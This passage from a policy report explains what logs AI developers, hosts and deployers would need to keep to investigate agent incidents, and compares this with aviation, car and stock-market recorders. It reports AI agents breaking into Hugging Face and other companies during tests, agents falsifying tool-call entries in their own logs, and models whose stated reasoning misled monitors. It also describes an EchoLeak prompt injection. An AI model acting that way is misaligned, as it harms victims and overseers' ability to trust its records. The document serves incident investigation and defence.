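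The company that holds these records can change within months. When Fable 5 arrived in June, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) and the June version of AWS's *Data retention*. AWS now keeps the data itself, reviews it on Anthropic's behalf and shares none of it. Google tells Fable 5 customers on Google Cloud that they must share data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays with Google. An investigator would have to find out which is correct before knowing where to send a request.

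### What a zero-retention contract removes

Under a *zero-retention contract*, the provider stores neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and others with confidential material ask for these terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic grant them to customers they approve.

The contracts have exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. The contracts also do not cover features that need storage to work, such as uploaded files. The provider would keep no text from an ordinary exchange in which the model behaves strangely without breaking a usage rule.

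Under a zero-retention contract, the deployer can still log everything, and no other company can hold the full record. OpenAI's terms also make customers with zero retention responsible for meeting any legal duty to report. If the hotel has such a contract and has left its own logging off, nobody can reconstruct why the agent cancelled the bookings.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been looking for ways to detect misuse while leaving the records with customers. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers have to set up storage that they control. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would similarly let customers keep the monitoring data in their own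 cloud storage. These designs protect confidentiality, but they leave the evidence with the company whose agent may have done the harm, so a preservation duty would have to bind that customer as well as the developer.

For some customers, OpenAI also stores encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. A statute could therefore open those logs to an investigation without lengthening their retention period.

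Competition has affected how much data developers keep. After OpenAI's preview, Anthropic offered eligible business customers temporary zero retention for the Fable models, which on Bedrock runs until 31 December 2026. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pressure from enterprise customers. The headline overstates the change, because the 30-day rule remains the default. Still, the episode suggests that a developer that keeps more data than its rivals may lose business, which is a reason to set a legal minimum for all developers.

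### The Microsoft logs of 2023

A customer's view of its own records can depend on what it has bought, as it did during an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. Microsoft traced the activity to a group it linked to China. The group had entered the email of more than 20 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, described the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

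The State Department had detected the intruders with a log that recorded when someone opened individual messages. Microsoft included this log only in its more expensive licences, so customers on the standard tier could not have found the intrusion in the same way. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pressed Microsoft to make the logs more widely available. In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to provide more of them at no extra charge and to lengthen the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days.

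Microsoft could already produce these records and chose on commercial grounds which customers received them. After a serious intrusion and government pressure made that choice embarrassing, Microsoft changed it within weeks. AWS and Google do not require a premium licence for their AI logs, but if a log is off by default, a customer who neglects to turn it on can also end up without records.

### How a victim could trace an agent

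Someone whose systems an agent has entered starts from the other end of the chain, with their own logs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events and still could not identify the model. A server normally records the time of a request, the network address it came from and any credentials used. The address often leads to a hosting company. If that company has kept the right records, it can match the address and time to a customer's account. The customer can then find the log of the agent's run, which shows which model was used.

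Each step works only if a company has kept a record and is willing, or legally required, to search it. An agent that routes its traffic through another machine adds a step. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection itself.

Researchers have proposed *agent identifiers* to shorten this search. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, because two copies of one model may have different instructions and tools. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as who is responsible for the instance. Like a car's number plate, the identifier could be visible to everyone, while only certain bodies could trace it to the user.

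A written label is easy to forge, so the identifier also needs a cryptographic signature. In 2025 OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests, which lets a website verify that a visit came from OpenAI's service.

Identifiers would work well when an agent makes a mistake through its normal channels, such as ordering the wrong goods from a shop. They would help less with the break-ins of 2026, because traffic that leaves by an unplanned route would probably not carry one. A host could reduce this gap by logging every outgoing connection from the machines that run agents, whether or not the agent identifies itself. The victim would then need only an address and a time to have the connection traced.

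### Duties proposed for hosts

That search ends at a customer's account, which is useful only if the host knows who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks modelled on those that banks make on their clients. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. A host can measure computing power without reading a customer's data, so the scheme would require little information that hosts do not already have from billing.

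The proposal was designed to reveal who trains the most powerful models, including foreign developers who rent chips they could not legally import. Running an agent takes far less computing power than training its model, so a threshold high enough to catch only frontier training would miss nearly every deployer of an open-weight agent. Tracing those deployers would require identity checks at a much lower level of use, which would intrude correspondingly more on ordinary customers' privacy.

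A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could assist malicious hacking. A second proposal, in September, would have required companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or that own very large computing clusters, to notify the department every quarter and answer questions about security and safety tests.

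The September proposal followed from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final version of either rule. Even if the September rule had taken effect, companies would have had to tell the government only whether they had large models and clusters and something about how they tested the models, and would not have had to keep activity logs.

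### Where the duty should fall

A developer that serves its own model should have to record, investigate and report, because it has both the text and the means to explain it. The deployer should keep a record of what the tools did. If only the developer had a duty, an investigator would learn that the model had requested eleven cancellations, but not whether they took effect or which guests to warn. If only deployers had one, a thousand hotels might each see one strange event, and none would notice the pattern.

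When a host serves another developer's model, the law has to divide the duty between them. The host should keep the log and, once somebody confirms an anomaly, preserve the relevant part and give the developer what it needs to investigate. The developer should then find the cause and report it. The developer could not carry the whole duty because it cannot see the conversations. The host has the text, but it does not know how the model was trained and sees only its own customers. If a fault appeared a few times on each of four hosts, all four could mistake it for noise. The law would also have to override contracts that forbid the host to share data, as far as privacy law allows.

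When a deployer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, only the deployer can keep the activity log. The host can verify who the customer is, record which account used which network address, and preserve a machine's disks when an authority asks. The developer can collect reports from deployers and warn the others, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. If the law binds only the deployer, a dishonest one will keep no log, and the host's records may be the only evidence left. A law that binds only the host may let investigators find out who ran the agent but not why it acted as it did.

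Testing needs separate treatment because an outside evaluator may take the deployer's role by running the agent, yet have no product or customers. A duty limited to companies that use a model in their own business would not have covered Irregular, the firm that alerted the developers to the break-ins during its tests.

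## What a log must contain to explain a behaviour

The hotel's reservation system already has a record of the eleven cancellations and their times, but it doesn't explain them. An investigator would ask what the agent did, on whose instruction and with what permissions, why it did so, and whether it would do so again. If the relevant companies logged the right fields, the investigator can answer the questions about actions, instructions and permissions almost completely, but the log can provide only evidence about the agent's reasons. Somebody has to run the model again to find out whether the behaviour would recur.

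Investigators have asked much the same questions in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI about the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, to also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

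### From questions to fields

To establish what happened, an investigator needs the model's full input and output text, every tool call with all its arguments, and every result, including errors. The arguments matter as much as the command. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Hugging Face attack, every destructive command that the agent sent to a cloud service included a setting that makes the service simulate the action without performing it. A log containing only the command names would have made it look as if the agent had carried out those actions.

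Finding out who gave an instruction is harder when agents work in groups. Of 30 agent runs that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. The log therefore has to separate the standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the user's message, text that a tool retrieved from a web page or an email, and messages from other agents. Every run also needs an identifier and links to the run that started it and the runs whose messages it read.

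The log should list the accounts and credentials the agent held, the tools it could call and the limits on its task. If a person approved an action, the log should record who it was and the request as it appeared on their screen, since a clerk who approves "tidy up the bookings" has not approved eleven cancellations. It should also record each filter's decision and whether the filter was on, because a blank field could mean either that the filter allowed the action or that nobody had switched it on. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, ran the tests behind the 2026 break-ins without their usual safeguards.

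Evidence about a model's reasons comes from its chain of thought and from the exact text it had in front of it at each step. When a run gets too long for the model to take in, the surrounding software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Anthropic revisited a run of nearly 1,900 actions by Claude Mythos 5 and asked the model, at many points in it, whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers before the second compaction acknowledged that they might, compared with about 40 per cent after it. The summary seems to have changed something important, and an investigator can find out what only if the log holds both the original text and the summary that replaced it.

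Anyone who wants to repeat the event also needs the exact model version, the settings that control its random choices, and the software and hardware that served it. The following table shows a made-up entry for the fourth of the eleven cancellations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry 212 of run H-7731, started by the hotel's mailbox program; no other agents |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:31.204 UTC |
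| Model | Exact version number and a fingerprint of the model file |
| Serving | Software build 8.14; chip type B; server 0417 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7; seed 90210117 |
| System prompt | Hotel's version 12, stored once and referred to here |
| New input | Result of entry 211: booking 5520 cancelled |
| Earlier text in view | Entries 1 to 211 in full; no compaction |
| Chain of thought | "Same week, same room type. Clear the conflicting bookings before confirming the move." |
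| Tool call | Cancel booking 5521; refund: yes; notify guest: no |
| Permissions | Mailbox account: may create, change and cancel bookings |
| Filters | Provider's misuse filter on, no objection; hotel's limit on bulk changes off |
| Human approval | None required, none given |
| Result | Success at 14:07:31.690 |
| Link | Fingerprint of entry 211 |

This entry suggests that the agent treated the other bookings as conflicts, and the investigator can check the reservation system to see whether any conflict existed. It also shows that the hotel had left its own limit on bulk changes turned off. No single company could fill in every line, because the company that serves the model knows the build, the chip and the seed, while the hotel knows the permissions and the result. The investigator can match their records only if both carry the same run number and the companies' clocks agree.

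### The scheme of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. They draw on how aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits to a pilot's error.

*System factors* are the properties an agent carries from one use to the next, including its training data, training methods and feedback, system prompt and *scaffolding* (the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes on its tool calls). *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous task, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The hotel's agent might have overlooked a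 line in the guest's email, misread "move by one night", decided that cancelling was an acceptable way to make room, or typed the wrong booking numbers. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify failures and do not claim that an agent thinks as people do.

Their table of information needs shows which causes each record can help reveal. The model's reasoning, its responses and the log's times and identifiers can help reveal all of them. Details of the tools help identify only contextual causes, and the developer's change logs only system factors. An investigator with a perfect transcript may therefore still be unable to find the cause. Nobody could have found the cause of GPT-4o's flattery by reading conversations, for example, because the cause was how OpenAI had combined several changes to training.

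Ezell and colleagues also distinguish what belongs in a report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it:

| Records | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training details, change logs and secure access to the same version of the model |
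| Tools | Name, version, abilities and access requirements | Every attempted action, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public information showed that the filters had missed the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures would probably need different repairs, and investigators could tell them apart only by examining the assistant's logs and reasoning.

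The events of 2026 suggest adding rows to the table of information needs for human approvals, messages between agents, and hardware. The scheme depends on companies keeping everything for an initial period, and for longer in the case of agents that make purchases or financial decisions. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible when a customer has a zero-retention contract.

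An international standard may eventually settle the format. ISO and IEC, which publish many of the world's technical standards, are drafting ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, and sent the full draft to national standards bodies for comment and a vote in 2025. The draft describes common logging functions and an agreed way to name events and their details, which would make it easier to combine the hotel's half of an entry with the provider's. However, companies would have to follow the standard only where a law or a contract refers to it.

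### When the fault lies outside the model

A log must record the software and hardware in use because faults in them can change a model's answers. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after Anthropic made an unrelated change to how it distributed requests among servers. Another fault, a misconfiguration on a different group of servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler (the program that translates code for a chip), could make the software discard the most probable next word.

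Anthropic serves Claude on several makes of chip, and the faults affected them differently. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A log with only the model's name, the prompt and the answer would not show why one answer was good and another bad. If the log also included the server and the software build, the bad answers would start to cluster around particular servers or builds. Anthropic's engineers were slower to see this pattern partly because privacy controls limited their access to users' conversations.

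Under the definition proposed earlier, the foreign characters were anomalous behaviour until Anthropic traced their cause. An investigator without the serving fields might have spent weeks looking for that cause in the training data, where it wasn't.

### Why a replay may not repeat the event

Even with a complete log entry, an engineer who runs the model again often can't reproduce the eleven cancellations.

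A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the serving software usually draws one at random. The *temperature* controls how often it draws unlikely tokens, and the *seed* is the number used to start the random draws. If the model gives a 2 per cent chance to cancelling another booking at some step, an engineer who replays that step without the seed will see the cancellation about once in fifty attempts.

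The seed may not be enough to reproduce a run, because chips round their results. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, rounding each time, it gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and one chip may change its order when it handles a different number of requests at once. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from that token. Longer runs are less likely to repeat exactly. If every action had a 99.9 per cent chance of repeating exactly (an invented figure), a run of 1,900 actions would repeat in full only about 15 per cent of the time.

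The world outside the model has also changed by the time anyone investigates. The victim has repaired its website and the bookings are gone. When Anthropic reran parts of its incidents over several steps, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, which the company acknowledges cannot perfectly reproduce the original setting.

Investigators can still *resample*, which means restarting the model many times from a chosen point in the stored text, with one detail changed, and counting how often the behaviour recurs. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. With the text unchanged, the model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of reruns. With an added registration record showing that the business was several years old, the rate was 67 per cent. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the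 rate to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour apparently depended on signs of permission and hardly at all on whether the target was real. This finding meets the standard for an explanation proposed earlier.

Resampling also guards against reading too much into one run. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described this as grounds for cautious optimism. When researchers later restarted the model from the same point, it stopped in only about 5 per cent of reruns, and Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky. Google's claim that Gemini acted appropriately because it stopped should also be tested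 by resampling.

Investigators need access to the model to test whether it would repeat a behaviour. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. Restricting access to a model that had just broken into another company was reasonable, but it meant the investigation had to rely on what the agents had done and written at the time.

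### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought looks more like an explanation than any other field in the log, and it can be very useful. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they cheated. But the chain of thought is still text the model produced, and it may omit or misstate what led to the action.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry while its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic publicly stated that the model had believed this. In September, it withdrew the claim and said that it should not have inferred a belief so firmly from the model's own words.

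The company showed each tool result from the run, without the surrounding text, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgement in its chain of thought about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then added stronger signs of reality just before the model committed to the upload. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead with the upload in roughly 45 per cent of reruns, about as often as before. Uploads should have become rarer if the stated belief had been driving them.

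But what the model took to be real did have some influence on its behaviour. When the added text stated unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet, the model abandoned that route to the upload every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic thinks the model interpreted evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, and it found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest.

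Asking the model afterwards is of limited help. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. Opus 4.7 said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had permission to enter the real company's system, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

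A persuasive chain of thought can also mislead the software that reviews the log. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about half when given only the messages, tool calls and results. The log should store the reasoning in a separate field so that a reviewer can judge the actions before reading it. Developers should also record whether they penalised the model in training for the content of its reasoning, because Ezell and colleagues cite research in which such penalties led models to hide bad behaviour.

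### Protecting the record

Records need to be protected from being altered by the system they describe. METR estimates that over 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained tool-call entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

One defence is a *hash chain*. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. Every entry in the chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, eₙ the nth entry and hₙ its fingerprint, then

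hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Anyone who alters entry 212 changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 213. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint as well. That is easy for anyone who controls the whole log, so the company should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint somewhere outside its control, such as with a regulator. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes and contains none of the log's text.

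A chain shows that somebody changed a record but cannot restore the original. To keep the original recoverable, the log has to be in separate storage, under different administrators and credentials. The agent's machine should only be able to send entries to this storage, and software outside the agent's control should write them. Numbering the entries and marking the end of each run would expose gaps. Many of METR's transcripts lacked some activity, and an unknown share appeared to end too early.

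Neither measure helps if an entry is false when it arrives, since the chain will preserve a false record of a tool call just as it would a true one. The remedy is a second record, kept by the system the agent called. If the agent's log contains a harmless query but the reservation system recorded a cancellation at the same moment, one of the two records is wrong.

### What the logs revealed about the Hugging Face attack

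Hugging Face's reconstruction drew on two such records. It recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 9 to 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company explains that it took the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, and matched them to logs from its own platform. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. A log that kept only successful actions would have left out most of the attack.

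Hugging Face used AI agents for its first analysis of its event log, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their filters could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. METR encountered similar filters at OpenAI until the company lifted them. An investigator can therefore have a complete log but no tool that will read it, so a regulator should arrange access to one in advance.

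Hugging Face could establish on its own what the agents had done and which credentials they had reached, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn who had instructed them and why they acted. METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, which differs somewhat from OpenAI's first report that they were searching for solutions.

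The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. By this test, the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Regulators could use the same sampling method to estimate how much is missing from a log without relying on the company's word.

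Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI over six days. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one left a large amount of data out of an early chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had slanted its summaries. The broad sequence of events looks solid because the messages and transcripts corroborate each other, but the individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

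### Anthropic's search through stored runs

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 stored evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. By this account, Anthropic discovered the cases itself and told Irregular on 27 July, whereas press reports said that Irregular had warned the developers. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Some of the events dated back to April and had stayed in Anthropic's records unnoticed until the review.

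The search was quick partly because an AI agent had chosen which transcripts to examine, and the agent missed some. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about break-ins but provides little evidence about anomalies that leave no network address behind, and the review again relied on the developer's own model.

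The search was difficult because the log lacked one field, a record of each machine's actual outgoing connections. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false. A company's intentions for a machine are a poor guide to what it can reach. With the missing field, a simple query would have found all four incidents, possibly on the day they happened.

### What to keep, what to sample and what to save after an alarm

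Text is cheap to store. If a provider handled, for illustration, a trillion tokens a day and stored each as a 4-byte number, it would need 4 terabytes a day, and a year's text would fill 73 disks of 20 terabytes. Screenshots, tool results and settings would add to this. An agent's software often resends the whole conversation at every step, so an agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps can create a million tokens of new text but send about 500 million. To avoid storing the repeats, the log should store each passage once and refer back to it.

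The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token, take up far more space than the text. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes in each layer would produce 2 megabytes per token. A trillion tokens a day would produce 2 exabytes, enough to fill 100,000 20-terabyte disks every day. No law could sensibly require providers to store that much, and it would rarely be necessary, because an engineer who has the stored text and the same version of the model can recompute the activations by running the text through it, apart from small rounding differences.

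A provider should therefore always keep the complete text log, with the fields in the sample entry, for its own tests and for agents that can act on the outside world. It should also keep its change logs and a copy of every model version it has tested or released. Keeping logs for thirty days would be too short, as the Medicare case showed, and Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. A year of text costs little to store, so the serious argument for deleting it early is privacy.

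Ordinary chatbot conversations are more numerous, more personal and mostly harmless, so a random sample would be enough after a short initial period. A sample can reveal a broad change such as GPT-4o's flattery. For part of the sample, the provider could also store the probability the model gave to each token it produced, which would help an engineer judge whether a strange reply was almost certain or an unlikely result of chance.

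Activations, copies of a machine's disk and memory, and the full state of the tools are worth saving only after an alarm, for the run concerned and any runs linked to it. They have to be saved before anyone repairs the system. On 6 July 2026, a day after opening its security incident, OpenAI replaced the software its agents had been misusing with a fresh installation. OpenAI says this erased every message the agents had left on their earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. A copy of the old system would have preserved the messages the agents wrote to one another while there was still time to warn Hugging Face.

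## Compulsory record-keeping in other industries

When OpenAI reinstalled the software its agents had been misusing, it lost the messages they had left there. It is illegal for an American airline to wipe a plane's recorders after an accident. Record-keeping rules also cover carmakers, stockbrokers and cloud companies, and regulators wrote several of these rules after existing records were not enough to explain an event.

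### Flight data and cockpit voice recorders

An airliner carries one recorder for measurements from its instruments and controls, and another for sound in the cockpit. According to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, American commercial flights first had to carry a data recorder in 1958. Those early recorders captured only altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time, on metal foil or wire. A modern data recorder keeps the most recent 25 hours of at least 88 types of measurement, in memory built to survive impact, fire and seawater.

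The federal rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, lists each measurement that airlines must record. The list has grown largely because investigators kept needing measurements that nobody had recorded. In 1987 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, required 6, 11 or 17 measurements, depending on when a plane was certified or built. Two Boeing 737s then crashed, in Colorado in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people. Neither recorder had stored the position of the rudder. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, took more than four years to conclude that the rudder of the Pittsburgh plane had probably moved the opposite way to the pilots' command. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) added further measurements and cited the two accidents as the reason.

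When it proposed those additions, the FAA also hoped the industry could use the data to spot trends and modify planes before an accident happened. The main expense is refitting planes that are already flying, which is probably why the 1987 rules required less of older ones.

Cockpit voice recordings can be lost when the retention period is too short. Most American airliners have kept only the last two hours of sound. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and because nobody switched off the recorder soon enough after landing, it recorded over the event. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25 hours. After a serious accident, the operator must also keep the voice and flight data recordings for at least 60 days, or longer if the FAA or the NTSB asks.

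American law protects cockpit voice recordings much more strictly than flight measurements because they contain people's conversations. The U.S. Code forbids the NTSB to publicly disclose any part of a recording. The NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* confirms this but says the agency may release a transcript, and in practice it publishes the parts relevant to the accident. Under the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, people who sue an airline ordinarily cannot obtain more than this, although a judge can make an exception after examining the material privately if a fair trial requires it. The FAA does not use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, according to the rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED*. Without these limits, pilots would have much more reason to resist being recorded throughout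 their careers.

### Event data recorders in cars

Most new cars contain an *event data recorder*, usually part of the electronics that fire the airbags, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Carmakers were already fitting these recorders voluntarily when NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, issued *Event Data Recorders* (2006). The rule, Part 563 of NHTSA's regulations, sets uniform requirements for what the recorders store, how accurately they record it and how investigators can retrieve it. It applies only to cars that have a recorder and does not require carmakers to install one, although nearly all now do.

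A car's event data recorder saves data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. The data include speed, use of the accelerator and brake, and whether the driver wore a seat belt. If an airbag fires, the recorder must lock the data so that a later event cannot overwrite them. The carmaker must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale, so that investigators do not depend on the carmaker's cooperation.

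Crash recorders in cars helped investigators in a case that closely resembles anomalous behaviour in an AI model. In 2010 many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. NHTSA read the recorders of 58 crashed cars, and 35 showed no braking, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. However, the recorders relied on the cars' own electronics, which were under suspicion. NASA engineers therefore examined the electronics separately and found no fault that explained the reports.

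In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to work out how long a vehicle's event data recorder needs to run. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings of each measurement from 10 to about 200. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) lists three subsequent petitions to reconsider, from the carmakers' trade association, a committee of automotive engineers and the manufacturer FCA US. In May 2026 NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave carmakers a four-year schedule starting on 1 September 2028. According to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a quarter of new vehicles must comply in the first year and all of them from September 2031, 16 years after Congress acted. The change requires very little extra memory, but carmakers redesign their electronics on long production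 cycles.

The same 2015 law made the data the property of the car's owner or, for a leased car, the lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order to access the data, with a few exceptions, such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. The law does not itself require the owner to preserve the data.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did not publish their explanation until the end of September. The trades had passed through many brokers and exchanges, each with its own records. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reported that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from systems that were incomplete, inaccurate or slow. Sometimes two sets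 of records had no identifying field in common, so nobody could reliably match them.

The SEC proposed a single market-wide log within three weeks of the 2010 crash, and in 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build it. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* also traces that decision to what the SEC had learned from the crash. The exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

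The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, records each order from its origin through every broker and exchange that handles it, including changes and cancellations. Each company gives the order its own identifier, and the system links these into one history. An older system that the SEC still uses covers only completed trades, so it cannot be used to detect *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to move the price. The SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff may use the CAT only for regulation. Commercial users and private litigants are not allowed to have the data.

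According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency expected in 2016 that the consolidated audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from higher volume. The 2016 plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. On those figures, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 in the estimate to about $1.60.

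The exchanges' budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million. Much of the saving came after the SEC relaxed the deadlines for linking orders, allowed cheaper storage for older data and cut back a search tool. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026), a further amendment in March 2026 allows the exchanges to delete data more than three years old and to create some provisional links only when a regulator asks for them.

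A separate dispute arose over the original plan to collect investors' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. A trade association argued that this breached the constitutional right to privacy. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. It dropped the requirement for American individuals' names, addresses and years of birth in 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the customer details already stored. Regulators now see a code for each customer, which lets them follow one person's trading across brokers, but they have to ask a broker to learn who the person is.

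A federal appeals court threw out the log's funding arrangement in July 2025, after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and the trade association. That same month, a Texas judge paused a class action that questions whether the log is constitutional, but brokers still had to report, according to Mondaq's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*. The SEC approved a second funding arrangement in March 2026, which drew another challenge within days.

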